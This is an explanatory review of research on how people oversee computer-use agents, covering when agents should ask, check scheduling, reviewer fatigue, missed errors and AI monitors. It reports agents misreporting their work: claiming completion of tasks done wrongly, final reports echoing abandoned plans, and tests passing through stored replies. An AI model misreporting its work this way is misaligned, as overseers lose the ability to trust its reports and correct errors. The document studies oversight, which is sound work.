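Hossain and colleagues and Yan both used prepared scenarios. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 participants oversee agents on live websites under four strategies. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and how closely they involved the person. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions by the agent, but not with equally strong gains in how often people corrected such actions once they were visible.

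Suppose an agent takes a problematic action in 20 of 100 bookings and people correct half of them, so 10 bookings go wrong. If reviewing the plan cuts the problematic actions to 10 and people still correct half, 5 bookings go wrong. Plan review has then halved the number of bookings that go wrong without making people better at correcting the agent. The remaining problems may also be harder to correct than the ones plan review prevented, which would make plan-based strategies look worse at correction than they are.

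An earlier study by He and colleagues found that supervising the execution helped more consistently than editing the plan, which seems to suggest the opposite. But they measured whether an older agent got correct results in a simulation. A plan can keep an agent away from a dubious reseller even if it doesn't help the agent pick the right entry time.

No strategy was best on every subjective measure, and trust differed most clearly between situations. Whether participants stepped in depended on the controls they had and on whether they recognised, while the agent was working, that a risky moment called for their judgement. For example, a parent with a stop button within reach may watch the agent tick "I accept the terms" and do nothing, because nothing on the screen shows that the terms rule out refunds.

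## Deciding when to interrupt the person

With a well-timed request, the person can see that a decision needs their judgement. But each request takes time, and most of an agent's actions don't justify one. For approvals, checks and clarifying questions alike, the problem is deciding whether the person's answer is likely to be worth the interruption.

### What a request is worth

Suppose an action has a probability q of being wrong, and stopping a wrong action in time avoids a loss of L. If the agent goes ahead without asking, the expected loss is qL. If it asks, the person catches the error with probability h, so the expected loss falls to q(1 − h)L, but the person spends time and attention worth c. Asking is therefore worthwhile when

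q × L × h > c

If a $150 non-refundable payment has a 2% chance of being wrong and the parent would catch 60% of errors, asking saves an expected 0.02 × $150 × 0.6 = $1.80. If the parent needs 20 seconds to answer and values their time at $30 an hour, asking costs about $0.17, so the agent should ask. These figures are illustrative, although 60% is also the share of overreach that people blocked in Yan's experiment when they had to approve every action.

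By the same calculation, asking before the agent adds tickets to the basket is worth only $0.003 if undoing a mistake costs $0.25. Even if the agent is certain to be wrong, it shouldn't ask, because a 60% chance of saving $0.25 is worth $0.15, which is less than the $0.17 cost of asking. Before the payment, asking is worthwhile once the chance of error exceeds about one in 540.

The basket figure depends on someone noticing the wrong tickets while they are still easy to remove. If the only later safeguard is the request before payment, the parent misses 40% of errors there, and each missed error costs $150. A request at the basket could then save up to $0.72 if the parent's two chances to notice the error were independent. They probably aren't, because someone who overlooks the date once is likely to overlook it again.

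The rule also doesn't account for sound actions that the person refuses. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people refused 8% to 14% of legitimate requests. If a parent wrongly refuses 10% of sound payments, and each refusal costs $5 in delay and repeated work, the value of asking before the payment falls from $1.80 to $1.31.

This reasoning applies expected utility, the average value of an option's outcomes weighted by their probabilities. In 1999, Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, used it to decide when software should act by itself. His example was LookOut, a program that read a person's email and offered to create calendar appointments. LookOut estimated the probability p that the user wanted an appointment, then chose between doing nothing, asking and acting. The expected utility of each option is

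EU(option) = p × U(option, wanted) + (1 − p) × U(option, not wanted)

Suppose acting scores 1 if the user wants the appointment and 0 if not. In the same two cases, asking scores 0.95 and 0.6, and doing nothing scores 0.4 and 0.8. With these invented values, LookOut should do nothing when p, the probability that the user wants the appointment, is below 27%, ask when it is between 27% and 92%, and act when it is above 92%. The thresholds change with the circumstances. For example, an unwanted appointment window is more annoying to someone concentrating on another task, so LookOut should be surer before opening one.

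### Choosing the moment and the question

The cost of asking depends on what the person is doing, which the agent usually doesn't know. In *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (2013) average the cost over the possibilities. If there is a 70% chance that the parent is free, when an interruption costs $0.17, and a 30% chance that they are in a meeting, when it costs $5, the expected cost is about $1.62, so the payment request is still just barely worth sending.

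An agent can often ask later instead of interrupting now, so Horvitz and colleagues count only what the person gains by getting a message now rather than when they would next have looked anyway. If plenty of tickets are left and the parent will look at their phone in ten minutes, that gain is close to zero. Horvitz and colleagues also allow several messages to share one interruption, which is worthwhile if their combined value outweighs the burden of reading them together. This supports the preference of two Magentic-UI participants, who liked getting several questions at once.

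For clarifying questions, the agent also has to choose what to ask. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give a procedure for this:

1. A language model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want. The agent works out the expected utility of its best action given those probabilities.
2. For each candidate question, the model predicts the possible answers and how each would change the probabilities. The agent then works out how well it could expect to do after hearing the answer.
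3. The value of the question is the improvement from step 1 to step 2, minus the cost of asking. The agent asks the question with the highest value, or acts if no question has a positive one.

If an agent is 70% sure which Saturday the family means, and choosing the wrong one would waste $150, a question that settles the date is worth $45. This is far more than the $1.80 for approving the payment, partly because the agent is much less certain about the date and partly because the parent reliably knows the answer.

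Dong and colleagues compared this procedure with rules such as "ask until the model is 90% confident". A fixed threshold ignores the stakes, so it treats a 2% chance of error the same when adding an item to the basket as when paying. They tested both approaches on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without any tuning, their procedure matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. However, someone has to assign values to outcomes and interruptions. This was easy in the games because the researchers set the scores, but a family planning a trip to an aquarium usually hasn't put a number on how bad it would be to end up at the wrong one.

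### Placing checks in a long task

The rule so far treats each interruption separately. But in a long task, an early error can spoil every later step, so the value of a check depends on when the next one will be. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) model this dependence in *When Should Users Check?*, where "confirmation" means a check of finished steps.

They began by watching eight people supervise three commercial agents on five tasks, such as booking travel and editing images. Participants tended to follow the same pattern:

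1. Confirm: they compared the result with what they had wanted.
2. Diagnose: if it was wrong, they went back to the beginning of the trace and read forward to the first wrong step.
3. Correct: they told the agent how to fix that step.
4. Redo: they waited while the agent repeated the work from there.

Participants confirmed in all 40 trials, diagnosed in 35 and corrected in 33. Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end. One of the agents let participants take control at any time, but six said they were still unsure when to look.

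Zhou and colleagues turn the pattern into a formula for the expected time to finish a task of N steps. Suppose the person has verified everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. The expected remaining time is

E(i, j) = cⱼ + P(i, j) × V(j) + Σₘ F(i, m) × [D(i, m) + gₘ + R(m, j) + V(m − 1)]

where the sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j, and

- cⱼ is the time the person needs to check the work at step j.
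- P(i, j) is the chance that all the steps after i, up to and including j, are correct. If pₘ is the chance that the agent gets step m right, P(i, j) = pᵢ₊₁ × … × pⱼ.
- F(i, m) is the chance that the first error is at step m, which is P(i, m − 1) × (1 − pₘ), with P(i, i) equal to 1.
- D(i, m) is the time to diagnose the error by inspecting each step from i + 1 to m.
- gₘ is the time to explain the correction to the agent.
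- R(m, j) is the time the agent takes to redo steps m to j.
- V(i) is the shortest expected remaining time from step i, or the smallest E(i, j) over all possible next checks j.

The person always spends cⱼ on the check. If the work is correct, they continue from j. If not, diagnosis, correction and redoing add to this amount, and they continue from the last step known to be right, m − 1.

A dynamic program finds the best schedule by solving the smallest remaining problem first and reusing the answer. It starts from the end, where V(N) is zero because no steps remain, and moves back one step at a time, computing E(i, j) for every possible next check and storing the best one. Correction time doesn't affect which schedule is best, because the person has to correct every error under any schedule. If a correction changes the agent's plan, the program runs again on the remaining steps.

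### A two-step example

The following calculation, which isn't from Zhou and colleagues' paper, applies their formula to the smallest interesting case, a task with two steps. It assumes that each step succeeds with probability p, and that checking, diagnosing one step and redoing one step each take one unit of time. It leaves out correction time.

Suppose the person checks after each step. Once the first step is verified, the remaining time satisfies V(1) = 1 + (1 − p)(1 + 1 + V(1)), which gives V(1) = (3 − 2p)/p. The first step takes just as long, so the total is

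(6 − 4p)/p

If the person checks only at the end, an error in the first step costs one unit of diagnosis and two of redoing. An error in the second costs two units of diagnosis and one of redoing. Solving the formula gives

(7 − 5p − p²)/p

Neither total includes the first run of the two steps, which takes the same time either way.

| Chance that a step succeeds | Check after each step | Check only at the end |
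|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 8.00 | 8.50 |
| 0.62 | 5.68 | 5.67 |
| 0.90 | 2.67 | 1.88 |
| 0.99 | 2.06 | 1.08 |

The two schedules perform equally well near p = 0.62. Below that value, an early check saves enough repeated work to justify the interruption. Above it, the person mostly spends time reviewing steps that were already correct.

With different times c for a check, d for diagnosing a step and r for redoing one, the early check pays when

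(1 − p)(r + pd) > pc

Much like the rule for money, this one compares the chance of an error times the time saved with the time a check takes. If a check takes half a unit instead of one, the crossing point rises to 0.78, so more checks are worthwhile when the interface makes them quicker.

Longer tasks favour early checks more strongly, because more work depends on the first few steps. Zhou and colleagues simulated a 16-step image-editing task in which each check took 10 seconds, diagnosing an error took 3 seconds per step and redoing work took 10 seconds per step. The best schedule had a check after nearly every step when p was 0.70 or less, but only one check, at the end, when p was 0.99. When they made four steps in the middle less reliable than the rest, the checks clustered around those steps.

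The best agents now score about 90% on OSWorld-Verified. If one of those tasks took 16 equally reliable steps, each step would have to succeed about 99.3% of the time to match that score. At that reliability, a final check would be enough if time were the only concern. The case for intermediate checks is stronger for the long workflows in *OSWorld 2.0*, most of which even strong agents fail to complete fully.

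### What the checking study found

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedule with 48 people, who each supervised simulated agents in online shopping, image editing and the cooking game Overcooked. The simulation fixed the agents' speed and errors so that only the timing of the checks would differ. To schedule the checks, the researchers assumed that an agent got each step right 87.5% of the time in shopping, 91% in image editing and 93% in Overcooked.

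Intermediate checks reduced the average time per task by 13.54%, from 265 seconds with only a final check to 229 seconds. The reduction was 17% in shopping, 16% in Overcooked and 7% in image editing. Thirty-nine of the 48 participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks, and 77% disagreed that the checks disrupted their work. Each check also took 38% less time on average, since people had to consider only the most recent steps.

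The benefit depended heavily on when the agent erred. Intermediate checks reduced the time taken by about 29% when the mistake came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the mistake came late.

The average saving probably overstates what people would gain in ordinary use. Each participant completed six comparison trials, all of which contained an error, and one extra trial that did not. At the step reliabilities Zhou and colleagues assumed, about a third of runs would contain no error, and in those runs an extra check only adds time.

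They also ran simulations in which errors occurred at random, and the results are somewhat reassuring. Over 5,000 runs per setting, their schedule was slightly faster than the best policy that placed checks at random with a fixed probability. Both used about the same number of checks, so most of the benefit seems to come from having the right number, with a little more from putting them in the right places.

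Three assumptions limit where the method applies:

- Each result is clearly right or wrong. This is true of a date but not always of a hotel. In the earlier study, an agent chose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport, and it was hard to say whether that was an error.
- The agent can redo any step. Nobody can redo a non-refundable payment in ten seconds. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is, and future versions of the model that count money and risk as well as time.
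- A check always finds an error if there is one. In 5 of the 40 trials in their own earlier study, participants failed to identify an error that was there.

The last assumption matters most for the aquarium tickets. If a parent checks the basket and doesn't notice that the tickets are for the wrong Saturday, the schedule still treats every step up to that point as verified, and a later diagnosis would start after the error.

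### Asking when the agent is uncertain

A schedule made in advance relies on the agent's average reliability. The agent could instead estimate its uncertainty at each step and ask a person only when that uncertainty is high. Under *A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for contact between agents and people, the agent contacts a person if its confidence in the next action falls below a set threshold. It also contacts them before an irreversible action, and when it is stuck in a loop or out of steps.

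*Uncertainty-Aware GUI Agent* (Hao, Wang and Zhou, 2025) describes RecAgent, a phone agent that uses a language model's judgement instead of a number to decide when to ask for the person's input. The model checks the new screen after each successful action. If input is needed, it writes a question, such as how sweet the coffee should be, and adjusts the next subtask to the answer. This works for preferences that come up during the task, but not for the final payment, because the check happens after the agent has already paid.

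*LEASH* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, October 2026) is the most thoroughly tested recent system of this kind. It uses uncertainty to decide when a small, cheap model should hand a task to a stronger one, Claude Opus 5, and never escalates to a person. It is relevant here because it tests how well an agent can recognise that it needs help, but its success rates don't show what would happen if a human received the requests.

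LEASH measures uncertainty from the small model's hidden states, the lists of numbers the model computes internally before it produces a word:

1. The small model attempts a set of practice tasks. The system stores its hidden states and labels them by whether the task, or the current subtask, succeeded.
2. On a new task, the system measures how far the current hidden state h lies from the average successful one and from the average failed one. The uncertainty score is u(h) = d²(h, success) − d²(h, failure), where d is a distance adjusted for how the numbers normally vary together. A high score means that the state looks more like past failures.
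3. The system computes a score before the first action and after each later one. If a score exceeds its threshold, Opus 5 takes over for the rest of the task.
4. The small model keeps watching. Every three steps it scores the situation again, and if the score is high, the system discards Opus 5's next action and has it reconsider with more reasoning.

The designers set the thresholds to hand over a chosen share of tasks. If they want to hand over half of all tasks, and 20% go to Opus 5 at the start, they set the later threshold to catch 37.5% of the remainder. The same method could limit how many requests go to a person.

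On OSWorld, the small model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B completed 37.4% of tasks alone and 73.7% with LEASH, which handed 64% of tasks over to Opus 5. Opus 5 alone completed 72.9% and cost $0.51 per task, compared with $0.41 for LEASH. Handing over the same share of tasks at random resulted in 61.7% completion. LEASH lost about half of its 12-point advantage over random handover when the researchers stopped monitoring Opus 5, so choosing the right tasks to hand over explains only part of the gain.

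The uncertainty score is fairly weak. It reached 0.609 for one small model and 0.575 for another at separating failing steps from successful ones, where 0.5 is chance. It did better before the first action, at 0.749 and 0.600, but a simpler method based on output probabilities reached 0.671 for the second model.

A rough calculation shows what 0.609 would mean for the person being interrupted. If the scores for correct and wrong actions follow bell curves of equal width, 2% of actions are wrong, and the threshold interrupts 10% of the correct ones, the trigger would catch about 19% of the errors. Only one interruption in 27 (3.7%) would concern a real error, and 1.8% of the actions that don't set off the trigger would still be wrong.

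Both of those figures are far above the one-in-540 threshold for asking before the $150 payment, but neither is high enough to justify asking at the basket. With a signal this weak, the agent should decide whether to ask mainly by how much is at stake. A better signal would help most with actions whose stakes fall between these two, where the benefit of asking roughly equals the burden of interrupting the person.

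Wang, Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their score estimates the chance that the small model will fail, not how much the stronger model would help. If both would fail, a handover achieves nothing. Likewise, if an agent is uncertain about a technical fault that the parent can't judge either, the catch rate h is close to zero and the request is worth very little.

Other work estimates uncertainty about individual clicks. *SafeGround* (2026) sets its threshold so as to limit the share of accepted clicks that miss, with a statistical guarantee. Such guarantees depend on new pages resembling the ones used for calibration, and *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?* (2026), which proposes a similar signal, recommends recalibrating when conditions change and doesn't regard the signal as sufficient for safe deployment. It is also unclear how well any one method carries over from one agent to another,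 which is the question behind *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026). And even a perfect estimate of this kind covers only whether the click will land on its target. An agent can be rightly confident that it is about to click the 12th when the family meant the 19th. (The alarm that Kumar and colleagues built into CURA watches a whole run and belongs with the question of when to stop.)

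### Predicting when the person would step in

An agent could also learn from the moments when people intervene. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people working with a browser agent on 400 tasks. Participants stepped in to correct errors, add preferences they hadn't thought to mention, and handle pages the agent couldn't operate.

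Some users hardly ever intervened, some did so often, some made brief corrections and handed control back, and some took over late and finished the task themselves. Guo and colleagues trained models to predict, before each action, whether the person would intervene, and to ask at those points. This training improved predictions by 61% to 63%, and in a live test users rated the resulting agent 36.8% more useful.

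This approach works well for preferences, because people are likely to intervene when they see the agent heading for something they don't want. It works less well for safety, because people can intervene only in errors they notice. A model trained on their interventions will therefore also learn not to interrupt where they tend to miss errors. If parents rarely stop an agent from accepting a ticket seller's terms, the model will predict that they don't want to be asked about the terms.

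### Do more requests make an agent safer?

Each request gives the person another chance to catch an error, and an unnecessary one takes only a little time. An agent that asks more often should therefore let fewer errors through, but only if people read the fiftieth request as carefully as the first.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who tires. After ℓ requests, the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

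r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

In a simple mathematical model of approval fatigue, the reviewer has a capacity of C requests and catches every dangerous action up to that point. Each further request lowers the catch rate by two percentage points, down to a floor of 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches half of the dangerous actions at the 50th request and 20% from the 65th onwards.

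Turan applied the model to 125 actions by coding agents, such as deleting files or deploying software, and labelled 83 as needing approval or blocking. A language model scored each action for risk, and the system sent those scoring above a threshold to the simulated reviewer. Dangerous actions could get through if they scored too low or if the reviewer was too tired to catch them.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if all are sent |
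|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every case, sending everything to the reviewer was less safe than sending about two thirds. This refutes the simple argument in principle, because more requests can reduce safety if the reviewer's attention runs out, but it doesn't show that they do so in practice. The reviewer is simulated, and as Turan says, the result follows directly from the assumption that reliability falls as requests accumulate. The model also has no rest breaks and treats a fresh reviewer as perfect.

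Two thirds of Turan's actions were dangerous because the set consisted largely of hard cases, so that fraction shouldn't be used as a target either. An agent buying tickets might take twenty actions, of which only the payment can do much harm. A parent who gets that one request is well below any plausible limit on how many they can review.

The evidence from real people is mixed. In Yan's experiment, some people judged all 18 actions and others judged only the 10 that a model had selected. The second group should have been less tired, but they blocked no more of the overreach. If people have a capacity in Turan's sense, 18 requests may well be below it.

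In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied a much longer period, analysing 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents, made by 400 repeat reviewers over seven months. Reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. The reviewers who became more approving also reduced their comments the most. Approval of human-written code in the same projects declined, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general.

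Yu and colleagues think habit explains this pattern better than well-founded trust does, but they can't rule out that the agents' code improved, which would make more approvals and fewer comments reasonable. All the agents received updates during the period, and the study didn't measure code quality. Even at the end, reviewers approved fewer than half of the submissions, so they were far from approving everything unread. Habit that builds up over months also differs from tiredness within a day, and rest wouldn't necessarily cure it.

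The original rule can include fatigue as an extra cost. If Turan's slope were right and the parent were already past their capacity, one needless request would lower their catch rate by two percentage points. That would cost about $0.06 for each later $150 payment with a 2% chance of error. Over ten such approvals, the parent would lose $0.60, on top of the $0.17 for answering the needless request.

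These figures depend on a slope that nobody has measured in people. An agent can drop requests like the one about the basket without waiting for better evidence on fatigue, because they aren't worth the interruption even if the parent never tires. Better evidence would change the decision about the payment only if it showed a very steep decline, since the benefit of asking is about ten times the burden of the interruption.

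## Whether people find the agent's errors

A well-timed request gets the parent to look at the agent's work, but it helps only if they notice what is wrong. They can check the finished steps partway through, by reading the basket before payment, or at the end, by opening the tickets.

Suppose the family wanted to go on Saturday the 12th, but the agent bought tickets for the 19th. Its summary reads, "I bought two adult and two child tickets for next Saturday from the aquarium's official site. The total was $138, under your $150 limit." The summary is accurate given how the agent understood "next Saturday", and nothing in it would make a parent check further.

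### Result, process and assumptions

The parent could check three things:

- The result is the tickets themselves. The printed date reveals the error in seconds, if the parent compares it with the date they had in mind.
- The process is the series of steps in the trace. The agent went to the official site, opened the calendar, picked a Saturday and stayed within the budget. These are all sensible steps, so a parent who checks only the process may well be satisfied.
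- The assumptions are the choices the agent made where the request left something open. "Next Saturday means the 19th" is the actual mistake, but it appears in the trace only if the agent happened to write it down.

An agent can get a correct result with a flawed method. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh describe a biology lab that asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group. Instead, it used the speed of a single fly, which happened to be close to the group average, so the answer passed the lab's automatic test. Someone who checked only the number would have trusted the same method with the next set of flies.

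The agent's summary is weak evidence about any of the three. In the coding sessions behind *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, agents' final reports mentioned about one action in eleven, and a language model that saw only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log. A short summary has to leave out most of the clicks, so low coverage alone doesn't make a report bad. But a fuller report was no sign of sounder work, because reports covered about as much of the work in sessions that later needed human correction as in the others. The further the agent had departed from its original plan, the more closely its report resembled that plan. If the plan named the 12th, the summary may too, even if the agent clicked a different date.

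### Errors that people missed in Magentic-UI

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants used Magentic-UI for the pizza, recipe and aquarium tasks that Mozannar and colleagues also describe. Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical faults, the person and agent together got 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 aquarium calculations wrong. The marking was generous because the agent's default choices counted as correct unless the participant had asked for something else.

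In the failed pizza order, the participant had added two side dishes. The log listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the basket held only two. In most of the wrong recipe lists, the agent hadn't scrolled through the site's appetizer section, although the heading was visible on screen. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated one. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of those three got the right answer.

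Many participants looked mainly at the final answer, or opened the trace only when something in the answer seemed odd. That is a reasonable way to save time, and it catches obvious errors. But it can miss errors that look plausible, such as tickets for the 19th instead of the 12th.

The sessions also appear to be the ones Mozannar and colleagues describe. Some participants' remarks match, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues write that the study "informed multiple research projects". The two papers therefore shouldn't count as independent evidence.

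### Flowcharts, citations and specifications

Participants had found the full trace long and repetitive, so the second study tested three shorter displays. The researchers made them by hand for tasks that Magentic-UI had already finished, and participants decided whether each answer was correct. Eight of the 12 participants had also been in the first study. The ticket examples in this table are invented.

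| Display | What it shows | How the ticket error might appear | Wrong answers caught | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The main actions, joined by arrows | "Choose Saturday", then "Add four tickets" | 39% | 391 s |
| Citation | A written answer whose underlined phrases open marked-up screenshots | "Next Saturday" opens a screenshot of the basket with the date highlighted | 52% | 390 s |
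| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of assumptions | "Assumed that 'next Saturday' is the 19th" | 65% | 525 s |

Each display had its own three tasks, so some of the difference may come from differences in task difficulty. But participants' explanations also point to a problem with showing only the process. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent had gone about it sensibly. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." A flowchart encourages this mistake because it shows that the agent chose a Saturday without showing which one.

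Participants took longest with the specification, and they went back to the full trace more often than with the other displays because some couldn't tell how a list of requirements related to what the agent had done. But participants liked the assumptions, which showed them what the agent could have done differently.

### Faster checks without more errors found

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the specification to the full trace. Clicking a requirement took the participant to the relevant step and screenshot, and an icon showed whether the requirement was met, unknown or contradicted. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, half of which were wrong. They used this interface for four answers and the ordinary trace for the other four.

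The paper reports its results as Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations, so that seconds and confidence ratings can share one scale:

g = J × (M₁ − M₀) / s

M₁ is the average with the new interface, M₀ is the average with the ordinary trace, and s is the standard deviation, which measures how much individual values vary. J is slightly below 1 and corrects for the overestimation of effects in small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. When participants caught a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the ordinary trace. Dividing the difference of −41 seconds by the standard deviation of about 62 gives −0.67, which J corrects to −0.65.

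| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to catch a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Time per answer, overall | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence after missing an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

With 12 participants, the intervals are wide, and the gain in speed could be zero. Participants made 37 correct judgements out of 48 with the new interface and 35 with the other. They may have found errors sooner with the new interface, but they didn't find more. The paper doesn't break down the judgements, but its averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface and accepted two more correct answers with the new one.

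The rise in confidence is worrying, though it is based on only 11 missed errors per display. The green ticks may be partly responsible, because the researchers based them on the agent's own account. A requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a tick. In the ticket case, the parent would see a tick beside "Tickets are for next Saturday" and feel surer that the date was right.

People may catch fewer errors in ordinary use than participants did in the study. Participants knew their job was to judge the answer and could use the browser freely, so many redid the task themselves. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life.

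### Comparing a study of coding agents

A larger study from October, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), looked at the same problem in programming. Thirty-six people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the researchers had planted a silent defect, an error that the automatic tests didn't detect. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

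They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They had rarely skipped checking altogether:

- In 65 of the 71 cases, they did some checking beyond the compulsory tests.
- In 40, they checked a risk that was specific to the task.
- In 35, the check produced evidence of the defect.
- In 30, they recognised what the evidence meant.
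- In 26, they then fixed the defect. They fixed two more by other routes.

In one task, the program had to add up a member's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example didn't reveal the error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund revealed it immediately, because the balance should have been zero. Opening the confirmation and counting four tickets is the parent's equivalent of rerunning the supplied example.

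After the first three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They didn't check more often in the second round, but they recognised defects more often when they did check. Practice could explain some of the improvement.

It is unclear how far these figures apply to web tasks. A programmer can run code on made-up inputs as often as they like, whereas a parent can't buy a trial set of tickets. But checking code takes more skill than reading a date, and advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects while beginners fixed 17%. The 39% average also depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted, since success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. The overconfidence may not carry over either, because people who missed errors with Magentic-UI's ordinary trace were only moderately confident.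 The finding most likely to apply to web tasks is that people can check diligently and still check the wrong thing.

### Choices the agent didn't mention

A parent can't question an assumption they don't know about, and the agent may not report it. Another option is to have a second AI model, called a monitor, read the agent's record and pick out the choices that deserve a person's attention. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built AgentMonBench to test how well models do this in software projects. It has three parts with 100 cases each:

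- In SpecGAP, the researchers deleted requirements from a project's specification. The monitor has to find behaviour in the code that the specification no longer covers.
- In SilentSwap, they changed five behaviours in each project so that the code contradicts the specification but still passes its tests. The monitor has to find the changes.
- In FeedbackTrace, the monitor reads a real coding session up to the point where the user objected to something the agent had decided alone. It has to identify that decision and the evidence for it.

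FeedbackTrace is the closest to the parent's situation. Eight models that received the original record cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions. When ordinary software first grouped each user request with the actions and responses that followed it, the range rose to 37% to 61%. For three of the models, the average rate with the original record fell from 67% in the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest third.

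A monitor that misses half of these choices can still be useful, since the person might otherwise hear about none of them. In one demonstration, a coding agent's connection tests passed only because they reused stored replies. The review led the agent to disclose that it had never tested the live connection.

FeedbackTrace takes its correct answers from users' objections, though, so it can't include a choice that the user never noticed. It also tests only the monitors, not whether people catch more errors with their help. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people given a list of assumptions caught no more errors than people without one. Nobody has yet shown that a monitor's findings would help a parent notice the wrong date.

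### Checking without screenshots

Screenshots are often the quickest way to check what an agent did, but a blind person can't see them. In *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave four blind or low-vision people a GPT-4 browser agent for a week. The agent reported completing 484 tasks but did only 189 correctly. It plainly failed at 113. In the remaining 182, the request left something open and the agent went ahead without asking.

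When someone asked for the cheapest sparkling water, the agent picked one of several flavours at the same price. In interviews, participants said that in 95% of such situations they hadn't realised there was a choice. A sighted person might have seen the other flavours on the page.

The agent in that study is old, but false reports also occurred in a recent study with GPT-5. Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Are We There Yet?*, had eight blind people use a desktop agent for three weeks, and it completed 52.5% of their 1,258 commands. In one case, it reported that Word had no suitable margin setting when the setting was there. In another, it chose to export a document as a PDF but never pressed the final Save button. The study didn't include web tasks, and some participants avoided giving the agent sensitive jobs such as banking.

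An AI description can replace the screenshot, but it may repeat the original mistake if the same model writes it. The blind participants in *Say It My Way* (2026), a study of AI tools that answer questions about images, often compared one tool's description with another's. For high-stakes matters such as medication labels, some wanted confirmation from a sighted person. Morae, the agent that Peng and colleagues went on to build, can use another company's model to verify the outcome. It also plays different sounds for clicking, typing and finishing an action.

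A blind parent could get more independent evidence from the aquarium's confirmation email, which their own screen reader can read without an AI model interpreting the text. But the email arrives after the payment, and *Navigation Alone Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that web actions often change a page before the user can inspect the result. The agent would therefore have to pause at the basket and give the parent the date and total as text copied from the site. Participants in the study by Kodandaram and colleagues similarly wanted to confirm actions that were hard to undo.

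Morae is designed to pause when it finds a choice that the user hasn't made. On tasks that needed a pause, it succeeded 65.6% of the time, compared with 50.8% for OpenAI's Operator. On tasks that didn't need one, it succeeded 44.8% of the time, compared with 55.5% for Operator, partly because it sometimes paused unnecessarily.

### Does the power to intervene put a person in control?

When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT agent, it told users, "you're always in control," and said they could interrupt the agent, take over or stop it at any time. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

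1. The person can interrupt, correct or stop the agent whenever they want.
2. A person who can stop the agent can prevent its errors from doing harm.
3. Therefore, the person is in control.

The second step also assumes that the person notices the error while there is still time to act. According to Passi and Singh, a person can intervene only if they know what the agent can and can't do, see enough of what it is doing, and have controls that work. In the systems they observed, companies had put more effort into the controls than into helping users understand and follow the work, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what happened.

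The experiments give little reason to assume that people will notice the agent's errors. People missed 11 of 24 wrong answers when judging them was their only task. This fits what Chen and colleagues found about recognising risky moments and what He and colleagues found about trust in faulty plans. Timing also matters, since a stop button can't help a parent who first notices the wrong date at the aquarium's entrance.

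The power to intervene is still worth having, because without it a parent who did notice the wrong date could only watch the payment go through. It gives people control over the errors they see. Designers therefore have to help them see more errors, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, collect several ways to try:

- The person commits to an answer first. The parent writes down "Saturday the 12th, four tickets, under $150" before reading the agent's summary, which keeps the summary from influencing what they expect to see.
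- The software asks a question that takes some thought, such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?"
- Software compares the agent's summary with the log of its actions and flags any conflict. This would catch a summary that named the 12th after the agent had clicked the 19th, but not the summary in the ticket example, which agrees with the log.
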